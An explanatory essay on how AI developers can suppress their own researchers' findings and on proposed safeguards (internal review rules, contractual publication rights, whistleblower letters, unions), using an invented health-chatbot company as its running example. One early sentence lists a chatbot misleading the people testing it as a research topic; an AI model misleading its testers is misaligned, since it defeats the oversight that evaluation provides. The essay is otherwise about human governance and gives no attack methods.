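# Proposed safeguards for research independence inside AI developers

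## How a company can stop research, and what a safeguard must do

Research independence is the ability of researchers to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without their employer changing or blocking them for commercial reasons. Employer interference is an old problem in medicine and government science. It drew wide attention in artificial intelligence in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, left the company in a dispute over a paper. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers employ researchers whose work includes studying faults in the company's own products. They may examine, for example, whether a chatbot treats some users worse than others or misleads the people testing it. Their findings can embarrass the company or delay a launch.

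Outsiders can do only some of this work. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. For several of the most resource-intensive systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training duration. The people best placed to find faults in these systems therefore often work for the companies that sell them.

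### Why AI companies publish at all

Companies can benefit from publishing research, even though competitors can read it. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, Hertzmann (2023), who has worked in several industrial laboratories, remembers a corporate lawyer who could not see why anyone would invent something and immediately tell every competitor. Hertzmann argues that companies should publish mainly because it makes the research better. Writing for strangers exposes holes in the reasoning, and peer reviewers give expert criticism that a company could hardly buy. Publication also helps colleagues find each other. As Hertzmann heard the story, Microsoft engineers building the Kinect game sensor searched online for work on estimating body pose and found that people at Microsoft had written some of the best papers. *Why do firms publish* (2022), a review of 164 studies, lists five incentives: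 access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, support for patents and other intellectual property, reputation, and help in selling products.

AI companies have let researchers publish in large part to recruit them. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, technology companies spent a decade drawing academics away from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the top companies began asking staff to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing. *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which draws on 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications, links heavier recruiting to more AI papers, but even while the promise lasted, firms chose to release the less commercially valuable ones.

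Counts of conference papers are consistent with this account, but they end too early to settle the matter. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, looked for acknowledgements of company funding in papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with one rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They warn that companies may simply have moved to their own channels. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which uses authors' employers rather than funding and runs to 2024, also shows company involvement falling from a peak between 2018 and 2021. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) attributes the retreat to fierce competition and the cost of models, and cites Meta's cuts to its research unit FAIR and Google DeepMind's six-month embargoes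 on papers.

A researcher's freedom to publish depends partly on how badly the company needs to hire people like her. A tight labour market protects her, but she can't control how long that protection lasts.

### What the employer controls by default

To publish, a researcher needs the text and the information in it, and most researchers also need a job afterwards. In the United States, the employer controls all three by default.

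Owning the text is the simplest way for a company to stop a paper. The Ninth Circuit's *17.11 Copyright Interests—Work Made for Hire by Employee*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, treats the employer as the author of a work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job. A work meets this test if the employee's job is to create that kind of work, she makes it substantially within authorised hours and places, and she makes it at least partly to serve the employer. A staff researcher's paper about the company's model will usually qualify, so the company owns the copyright unless it and the researcher have agreed otherwise in writing.

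Copyright covers a paper's wording but not its facts, so in principle a researcher could restate her result in new sentences. Confidentiality terms prevent this, because a company can treat test scores, user conversations and details of an unreleased model as confidential, and a study of the company's own product may contain little else.

Then there is the job. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either side may end employment that has no specified term, on notice to the other. Lawyers call this employment at will. Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, explains that an American employer can generally dismiss a worker without a written contract for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, and describes three exceptions that state courts have made:

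- An employer may not dismiss someone in breach of clear public policy (43 of the 50 states recognised this exception in October 2000). In the first such case, in California in 1959, the Teamsters union had fired Peter Petermann the day after he told the truth to a legislative committee, against the union's instructions to lie.
- A handbook or an oral promise can amount to an implied contract (38 states).
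- A minority of states require good faith in a dismissal.

California recognises all three, but they probably protect a researcher there less than they appear to. Petermann's union had told him to commit a crime, whereas a researcher who publishes an unwelcome result against orders has usually not refused to do anything illegal. In a 1983 case that Muhl recounts, Wisconsin's highest court held that a dismissal is not wrongful merely because the employee's conduct was praiseworthy or benefited the public. Illinois judges had taken a broader view two years earlier, so the protection depends on the state. Unionised workers are often better protected, because their collective agreements frequently require just cause for dismissal and provide for arbitration.

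An employer can use several powers over its researchers at once. In October 2026, OpenAI said that three researchers with whom it had parted ways had handled sensitive information outside its procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). That account may be entirely right, but OpenAI wrote the procedures, investigated the breach and decided the consequences. Companies also control speech outside America. Staff at Google DeepMind in London object to binding limits on what they may say in public (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

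Tenured professors have more protection than company researchers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes tenure and academic freedom as the conventions that protect scholars' independence, and some proposals would write similar protections into company contracts. But universities lack the companies' resources. According to Chesterman and Loy, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone.

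### Eight ways to stop a finding

Blocked papers make the news, but a company can stop a finding in other ways, most of which attract less attention. The examples below use an invented company, Norvel, which sells health clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

| What the company does | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Refuses the topic | A researcher proposes to test whether the chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write poor English, and her manager tells her to choose something else. |
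| Denies data or computing power | The manager approves the study, but the product team will not hand over the conversations it depends on. |
| Edits the paper | A lawyer changes "dangerous advice" to "variation in response quality". |
| Delays it | Reviewers sit on the draft for nine months, by which time Norvel has replaced the version she tested. |
| Vetoes publication | A vice-president rules that the paper may not appear anywhere. |
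| Reassigns the researcher | Norvel moves her to a project on response speed two weeks before she would have finished. |
| Dismisses her | Norvel fires her for "poor judgement" after she shows colleagues the draft. |
| Closes the team | Norvel drops the whole patient-harm group in a reorganisation, and nobody inherits its work. |

Edits, delays and vetoes usually happen during publication review, when the company checks a paper before staff may submit or post it. A safeguard that governs only this review leaves the other five routes open. It may also push managers towards them. If Norvel gives up its veto, for example, a manager who dislikes a study has more reason to refuse the data at the start.

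The early methods are also the hardest to detect. Refusing a topic may leave only one email as evidence, whereas a veto leaves a finished paper and an angry author. After a few refusals, researchers learn not to ask. Chesterman and Loy point to evidence that corporate research on AI safety leans towards work done before a product's release, such as testing, and away from problems that appear in use, such as bias. One would expect this pattern if companies steered people off awkward topics, but also if they simply paid for the research that helps them build the next model, so the pattern alone is not enough to establish which explanation is right.

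### When a company has good reason to withhold

Some of these moves are proper. Suppose a Norvel researcher finds a short prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to poison someone without detection. Publishing the prompt before the engineers have fixed the fault would help poisoners and hardly anyone else. A company can also fairly protect trade secrets by stopping an employee from publishing a training method it has spent heavily on.

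Developers also make the trade-secret argument about outsiders. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought a large say over what outside reviewers of their models could publish (recounted in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off on newer reviewers' reports. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers may say when it has made large cuts.

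A company may want to suppress a paper for other reasons even when the paper does contain confidential information. A safeguard therefore has to separate objections about confidentiality from other objections, and four questions can help. Can the company point to the harmful passage? Does its objection disappear once the author removes that passage? If it wants a delay, has it named the date or the repair that will end the delay? May the author tell readers that something is missing? Norvel, for example, could protect everything it has a right to keep secret by removing its secret chatbot instructions from the paper on poor English. If it still objected to the main result, secrecy would no longer explain the objection.

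These tests fail when the finding itself is dangerous, as with the poisoning prompt. Someone then has to weigh the danger against the public's interest in knowing, and it matters a great deal who does so.

### Five families of safeguard and four questions

Proposals for protecting research fall into five families.

- Internal rules are policies that the company writes and applies itself, such as a deadline for publication review.
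- Personal rights belong to the individual researcher, usually through her contract, and might include permission to publish after a fixed wait or freedom from a non-disparagement clause, a term that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company.
- Independent adjudication puts a dispute before a person or panel outside it whose decision binds both sides, unlike an ombudsperson, who hears complaints in confidence and can advise or mediate but usually cannot give orders.
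- Firewalled teams have a budget, staffing and a reporting line that managers with a commercial stake in the findings do not control.
- Legal mandates are duties and protections set by statute or regulation, such as whistleblower laws, which forbid retaliation against people who report certain dangers or violations through certain channels.

A safeguard's details matter more than its label, since a strong internal rule may do more than a weak statute. The details to check are who decides whether a paper can be published, who can invoke the safeguard (such as the author, her manager, a journal or a regulator), what happens if the company breaks it, and who can repeal it.

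The Norvel researcher has finished her paper, which shows that the chatbot gives dangerous advice twice as often to patients who write poor English. She submitted a draft 61 days ago and has heard nothing. Norvel might have promised on a policy page that it never blocks research for commercial reasons and completes every review within 60 days. Or it might have agreed in her contract that she may publish 60 days after submitting a draft, that Norvel may remove trade secrets if it lists each removal, that it cannot punish her for publishing on these terms, and that an outside arbitrator settles disagreements.

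| | Policy page | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Norvel's review committee | She does, once the 60 days are up; the arbitrator rules on disputed removals |
| Who can invoke it? | Any employee can cite it, but perhaps only as a request | She can, but a co-author without the clause cannot |
| What happens if Norvel breaks it? | She complains to a manager, and the press may take an interest | She brings a claim before the arbitrator |
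| Who can repeal it? | Norvel | Norvel and the researcher, by agreement |

The policy page can sometimes have legal force. Muhl describes how Michigan's highest court held Blue Cross to a personnel manual that promised dismissal only for just cause. But a company can prevent this by stating clearly that its policies create no contractual rights.

A company may be able to end even a binding policy. The leading case in California is the state supreme court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a policy of offering its managers other posts if their jobs disappeared, and said it would maintain the policy unless some change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992, and in court it chose not to offer further evidence that such a change had occurred. The court held, four to three, that an employer may end an open-ended policy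 of this kind after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned. Arizona and a few other states require the employees' consent. In California, Norvel could probably withdraw its 60-day promise with a few months' notice.

The contract clause does better on every row, but it has weaknesses too. Without the sentence about punishment, Norvel could let the paper appear and then dismiss its author. If Norvel breaks the clause, the remedy may be money paid a year later, although patients needed the paper sooner. Norvel also doesn't have to offer the same clause to the next person it hires.

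## The case for rules that the company sets and runs itself

Andrew Ng's letter *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* briefly argues that researchers need a clear internal rule that the company applies to everyone. Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, wrote it after Gebru left Google. He has submitted papers to publication review, set policies for other people's papers and, as a co-author, pulled papers that he thought were not good enough. He accepts that researchers and companies can have legitimate interests that conflict, and he doubts that one set of rules would suit every employer. But he is sure that the two sides should set expectations in advance and keep to them, because neither gains when a researcher puts a great deal of work into a paper and only then learns that she can't publish it.

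This is a demand for predictability, which a harsh rule could satisfy. Norvel could, for example, announce that it will never publish criticism of its chatbot, and apply that rule to everybody. Ng observes that many companies already reserve the right to stop any paper when it suits them. He asks whether they should, and invites readers to suggest fair rules but lists none himself.

### Why insiders might judge best

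A reviewer deciding whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret has to know what competitors already know and what the company plans to sell. If the question is whether the paragraph is dangerous, the reviewer has to know whether the engineers have fixed the fault it describes. Insiders already know these things, but a company would have to tell an outside reviewer its secrets first.

Insiders may also see ways to release a paper that an outsider would miss. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how two companies decide what to share. Cohere, a Canadian developer, withholds its proprietary training data and some performance improvements for business and safety reasons. The software firm ServiceNow is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products, and when it does publish, it replaces its own datasets with public ones. Using public data works well for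 a paper about a new method, but it would ruin the Norvel study, because readers could learn nothing from results on public data about how Norvel's chatbot treats Norvel's patients.

Internal review can also improve a paper. A colleague who knows the system may notice that the test conversations came from a version that no clinic ever used, which a journal's reviewers could not know. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that a strong majority thought institutions in the field should review work for potential harms before publication. But the same respondents had only moderate trust in most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook. They might well support review but object to the company making the final decision.

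Internal review can also be faster. An outside panel has to find members without conflicts of interest, bind them to secrecy and teach them how the product works, and researchers could miss a conference deadline while they wait. An internal reviewer could answer in a week, but could also cause delays, as Norvel's did when it held a draft for 61 days.

Some supporters mainly want critical researchers to work inside the company, and care less about who reviews their papers. Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech* argues that internal ethics teams matter because technology companies generally brush aside outside criticism, while these teams can query company databases and reach top executives. It concedes, in light of Gebru's case, that such teams don't guarantee accountability. VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020) likewise argues that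 ethical review has to happen where people build the technology, and offers it as a complement to law or a placeholder for it.

Companies say they welcome disagreement. "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing," a spokesperson said in Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), which Axios published the day after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The spokesperson was explaining how OpenAI decides its positions on public policy. A company can encourage that kind of debate and still keep a veto over papers.

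### A well-designed internal process

Ng's two conditions, clear expectations and consistent application, leave most of the process's design unspecified. A process that met them and also protected critical research would probably need the six steps below.

1. Norvel publishes its criteria before anyone starts a study. It may object to a paper that reveals a trade secret, exposes a patient's personal data, gives readers the means to do serious harm, or contains a scientific error. Embarrassment and lost sales are not on the list. The same criteria govern proposals, so that a manager can't refuse a topic on grounds that would not justify stopping the finished paper.

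2. Norvel names one person who decides, and that person has no stake in the product. Its head of research might qualify if her bonus does not depend on chatbot sales. The vice-president who sells to clinics would not. Naming her matters because an author cannot argue with an anonymous objection. Gebru titled one reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know who had started the complaint against her paper, as WIRED (2021) recounts. Complete neutrality is hard to find, however, in a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

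3. The decision-maker has a deadline, say 30 days, and silence counts as approval. She may extend it once, for a stated repair such as closing a security hole. Norvel has to apply the deadline to everyone, including the authors. At Google, 41% of approvals came after the deadline, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. When people break a rule that often, a manager can enforce it against the one author whose paper she dislikes.

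4. Norvel gives its reasons in writing. Each objection identifies a passage, cites one of the published criteria and proposes a change that would meet it. The reviewer also separates objections that the author must satisfy from scientific comments that she may reject. Otherwise a demand to "add balance" can work as a veto, since the author has no way to tell when she has added enough.

5. The author can appeal to somebody who took no part in the first decision. This could be a committee of senior researchers from other projects, with 14 days to answer and the power to overrule the head of research. Its members still work for Norvel, but they have to sign a written ruling that their colleagues can read.

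6. If the author loses, she may withdraw her name, or publish without Norvel's. Suppose the committee upholds an edit that turns "twice as often" into "somewhat more often". Withdrawing her name spares her from endorsing a sentence she thinks false, although Norvel may then publish the weaker version without her. Publishing without the affiliation gets the finding out while Norvel declines to stand behind it.

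The last right needs careful drafting. Norvel owns the text and the confidential data, so it has to license both in writing. Otherwise the author has permission to publish a paper that she may not copy. Readers also need to know that she worked for the company whose product she tested, and a note can disclose this without presenting the paper as Norvel's research. Removing Norvel's name must be her choice, not an instruction from the company. In Gebru's case, WIRED reports, a Google manager asked her to confirm that the paper would be either withdrawn or stripped of its Google affiliations.

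These steps deal fairly well with edits, delays and vetoes, and the first one makes it harder to refuse a topic. They do little for a researcher whose manager reassigns her or closes her team.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company follows such steps unless it publishes a record of them. Norvel could report each year how many papers its staff submitted, how long the reviews took, how many papers it stopped and on which criterion, and how many appeals succeeded. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021) gathered what firms had published about their ethics councils and review boards. The firms described their procedures but did not report detailed evaluations, so the study could not establish whether the procedures had halted any projects. Supporters of internal rules are defending rules that are run honestly, and outsiders need figures like those Norvel could report to tell which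 rules are.

### Why a company might keep its own rules

Norvel would write these rules and could ignore them. The main reason to expect it to follow them is that it needs its researchers. Curi says the best machine-learning researchers are extraordinarily scarce, and that pay packages for the most elite reached hundreds of millions of dollars during the 2025 hiring contest. One OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

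There are signs that this leverage works. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. They may be overstating their part, since Curi's sources also say that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents. These cases show that researchers can influence a company, but both concerned lobbying rather than the publication of a paper.

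Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Two senior people still at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of his criticism, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there and was writing in a personal capacity, said that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could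 approach $2 trillion, and few companies in that position would welcome such statements from their own team leaders.

So at least some researchers at Anthropic could criticise it severely while they worked there. But they were giving opinions about the company's strategy and the state of the field. They did not release unpublished test results, which is what publication review exists to control. Coxon did not expose a buried finding either. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Internal publication rules could come under the same pressure, since a 30-day review is much harder to honour when the paper would appear a week before a launch.

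### What scientists give up in order to publish

If researchers value publishing, a company that forbids it should have to pay them more. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and comparing the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across employers would mislead, because the strongest candidates may receive both higher pay and more freedom. The invented figures below illustrate this problem.

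| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist A | $90,000 | $100,000 and $100,000 |
| Scientist B | $120,000 and $120,000 | $130,000 |

Each scientist would give up $10,000 a year for the freedom to publish. The average offer is still $110,000 in each column because B, who is in greater demand, received more of the offers that allow publishing. Stern's method in effect gives every scientist her own baseline salary, which statisticians call a researcher fixed effect, and measures how far each offer departs from it. Jobs that offered more scientific freedom paid less when the baselines were included, but this result did not hold without them. With the baselines, it also held when Stern left out the offers from universities.

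Later work found that scientists vary widely around this average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay, and a few apparently regarded it as a burden. Those who wanted to advance knowledge asked for more compensation than those who valued papers mainly for helping them get jobs. More able scientists also asked for more, because they cared more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach conclude that a firm can keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind, though these hires will tend to be less able, and that a firm that wants top scientists will probably have to let them publish.

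This supports the incentive argument for the most sought-after researchers, but it also suggests how a company could satisfy them and still block important research. Both studies concern life scientists and examine freedom to publish in general. A researcher who wants papers for her career may be content if Norvel lets her publish on faster training methods but blocks the paper the public most needs, a study of patient harm.

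Stern's result also suggests that some of the very high pay in AI may be compensation for secrecy. The largest pay packages came after the leading companies had begun to restrict publication, which fits that reading, though competition for scarce talent would have raised pay anyway.

### Where bargaining power runs out

Some researchers can risk their jobs more easily than others. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so resigning cost him money, but he still held shares in OpenAI. The person who ran the tests may be a junior researcher who has no such assets or whose visa depends on her job, and she would have much less bargaining power.

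Threatening to resign is a clumsy way for a researcher to protect her study, even if she can afford to leave. Her value as a critic comes largely from her access to the company's data, which she loses the day she resigns. The threat may work if her manager believes it. If he doesn't and she leaves, the study probably ends.

A company can also take back what it has granted once hiring gets easier or a new executive arrives. Participants in *Still unsafe* (2026), a study of women's safety online, said that technology companies' commitments to ethics and safety were often fragile when priorities or leaders changed. The study cites Google's decision to weaken its AI principles as an example. In California, Norvel could probably withdraw its promises under *Asmus*.

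One response is for researchers to act together, so that protection depends less on any one person's market value. *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2021) recommended this after the co-leads of Google's AI ethics team, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs. Its 17 co-authors wanted collective action to support AI ethics researchers, especially those from marginalised groups, who may face more barriers to speaking out. They also wanted the profession to develop its own standards. Ng's letter ends with a similar hope that the AI community will agree on fair rules and so nudge companies towards balanced policies. Shared rules would let job candidates see which employers had adopted them and which had since dropped out. But each company would still run its own reviews, and a candidate would need another offer to act on this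 information.

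## The case for a personal right to publish and to speak

A researcher usually has the most bargaining power just before she accepts a job offer, when the company wants to hire her and she may have other offers. That power may not last, so supporters of a personal right to publish and speak want it written into her contract, where the company can't change it without her consent. Researchers could also win the right through a union's collective agreement, which would cover junior colleagues who could never have negotiated it themselves.

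A contractual right also shifts the burden of persuasion to Norvel. The author may publish unless the company can show a reason to stop her, whereas even a well-run internal process requires her to convince somebody there that her paper should appear.

A right to speak would let the Norvel researcher tell a reporter that the company neglects patients' safety, but she would need a right to publish to release the study itself, with its methods and numbers. A company can grant the right to speak and still block the study, because her test results remain confidential. AI researchers have so far campaigned mostly for the right to speak.

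### What a publication clause has to contain

A clause that protected the Norvel study might read like this:

> Sixty days after giving Norvel a draft about her work, the Researcher may publish it and discuss its results in public. Before then, Norvel may identify specific passages in writing and require her to delete them if they contain trade secrets, patients' personal data, or instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. Test results on a product in use are not trade secrets. Norvel may extend the period once, by 30 days, to repair a fault that the draft would help someone exploit. If Norvel does not object in time, she may publish the whole draft. If she disputes a deletion, she may keep the passage unless an arbitrator rules for Norvel before the period ends. Norvel licenses her to use the text and results for these purposes. It may not punish her for using this right or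 for refusing to give it up. The right continues after her employment ends and overrides any other agreement between them.

The clause is deliberately broad, so it covers blog posts and conference talks as well as scientific papers. It also covers discussion, because otherwise a researcher could publish a table of error rates but not answer a doctor who phoned to ask what it meant.

The review period runs from the day the researcher hands over the draft. If it ran from the day Norvel accepted the draft as complete, Norvel could delay publication by repeatedly asking for additions, such as another appendix. Sixty days also gives Norvel time to file a patent application before the paper appears, which may be necessary because publication can destroy patent rights in much of the world.

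The permitted grounds for deletion form a closed list. The sentence on test results is important because American law defines a trade secret partly by the economic value of keeping it secret, and a lawyer could argue that news of dangerous medical advice has that kind of value to Norvel.

Here is how the clause might work for the study of patients who write poor English.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
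|---|---|
| 1 March | She gives Norvel the draft, and the 60 days begin. |
| 12 April | Norvel's lawyer demands three deletions: the chatbot's secret instructions, a conversation that could identify a patient, and the finding that these patients get dangerous advice twice as often. |
| 14 April | She deletes the instructions and the conversation. She keeps the finding, because it is a test result on a product in use. |
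| 30 April | The 60 days end. No arbitrator has ruled for Norvel, so she submits the paper to a journal. |

If Norvel had not replied, she could have submitted the original draft on 30 April, including the secret instructions. That gives Norvel a strong reason to answer her. If the draft had exposed a security hole, Norvel could have delayed its submission until 30 May at the latest.

The right also has to continue after employment ends, or Norvel could respond to an awkward draft by dismissing its author on day 59. The right alone may not be enough, because Norvel will close her account when she leaves. She also needs permission to keep a copy of the draft and its supporting results with someone outside the company, such as her lawyer.

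The remedy is the hardest part to draft. When a company breaks a contract, a court usually awards the money that the other side lost, and a researcher whose paper never appears may have lost none. The clause partly avoids this problem because it lets her publish once the 60 days are up without an order from anybody, and Norvel has to start proceedings if it wants to stop her. She still needs a remedy for retaliation. The contract could set a sum in advance, such as a year's pay and the shares due to vest in that year, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

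No public employment contract from an AI developer seems to guarantee researchers the right to publish. Most employment contracts are private, so a few sought-after researchers may have negotiated such a guarantee. The press has reported on some AI developers' contracts because they restrict what staff may say.

### How other clauses can cancel it

A researcher signs many pages of agreements when she joins a company, and a term elsewhere in them can override a publication clause.

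A broad confidentiality clause is the most likely obstacle, since it can cover every result she might want to publish. An invention clause typically assigns everything she creates at work to Norvel and forbids her to use it without consent, which would conflict with the licence in her publication clause. A non-disparagement clause can bar her from publishing a conclusion even after she has removed every secret, since a paper reporting that a chatbot endangers patients reflects badly on the company that sells it.

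The invented clause deals with these conflicts by overriding other agreements, but a contract the employee signs later can replace it. An American employer that can dismiss her at will can generally also tell her to accept new terms or leave, so the clause bars Norvel from punishing her for refusing to give up the right. The riskiest moment comes when she resigns, because the company then asks her to sign a final set of papers and may hold something she wants.

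### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as saying that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Quartz reported that OpenAI had been telling departing workers it would revoke shares they had received as pay. According to Gizmodo, some had only a week to choose between signing and giving up their equity.

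Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Gizmodo noted that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the papers containing the equity terms.

OpenAI gave way about a week after the first report. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also told CNBC, which Quartz cited, that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it unless the promise was mutual.

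Press coverage and anger among staff led OpenAI to drop the terms within days, without a lawsuit, which might have taken a year. But the episode also shows how long such terms can last when the people who have signed them cannot mention them. The former employees regained only the freedom to criticise the company, not permission to publish confidential research.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

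1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate against critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
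4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand goes furthest because it covers confidential material. It would help the Norvel researcher only if her study counted as a risk-related concern and she had first tried the other routes. Even then, it would protect her only as someone raising an alarm. It would not help a researcher whose result is inconclusive or mildly embarrassing, though the paper may still be worth reading.

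The signatories revealed very little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more, as the letter suggested, or they may have had little more to tell. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while the agreements stand, and this is a good argument for the letter's demands, whatever the signatories knew.

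The letter asked companies for commitments. A company could withdraw these like any other policy, unless it wrote them into its contracts.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's London staff had a similar restriction in the contracts they signed on joining. It drew public attention after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military work and spoke to the press. Two researchers resigned over that work in October, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The colleagues found that they had promised never to disparage Google, even after leaving. Liguori had always been ready for Google to fire her over her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech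 Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

Wilkins recounts that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They doubted that Google could enforce it. One said that in that case its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

Google replied that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a spokesperson said, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. In early November an executive also assured UK staff that Google did not enforce the restriction against people who criticised the company after leaving. Google removed the restriction on former employees from the contracts it offers new hires, but as of 5 November it had not changed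 existing contracts. Staff wanted those changed too, because an executive's assurance still left them unsure what they could safely say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December Google was considering amending the existing contracts as well.

The staff had reason to want the change in writing. An English court might hold Google to its assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to win that argument after Google had sued her. Deleting the clause would avoid that dispute. Google's concessions concern former employees. They do not clearly free current researchers to criticise the company, and they do not give anyone permission to publish an internal study.

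### The DeepMind union drive

A union could negotiate such terms for everyone at once, and DeepMind's London staff are trying to form what would be the first recognised union at a leading AI developer. The campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons.

In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the wider staff had not voted. Management refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

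A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles recognition disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions asked the committee to confirm they have enough support for a ballot whose result would bind Google. As of 1 December, staff expected to vote soon. Estimates of how many people the union would represent range from about 1,000 to 1,200.

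Most of the union's demands concern military work. Staff want Google to end its agreements with the American and Israeli militaries and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and an independent body to oversee ethics. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork added a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

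Of the reported demands, the right to refuse comes closest to research independence, since it would give researchers some control over what they work on. But a researcher who could turn down a weapons project still couldn't insist on studying patient harm. None of the demands is for a right to publish. An ethics body might help if it could hear complaints about blocked papers, but the published demands don't include that role. The campaign against the lifetime clause, which concerns speech, bears more directly on researchers' freedom than any other part of the dispute.

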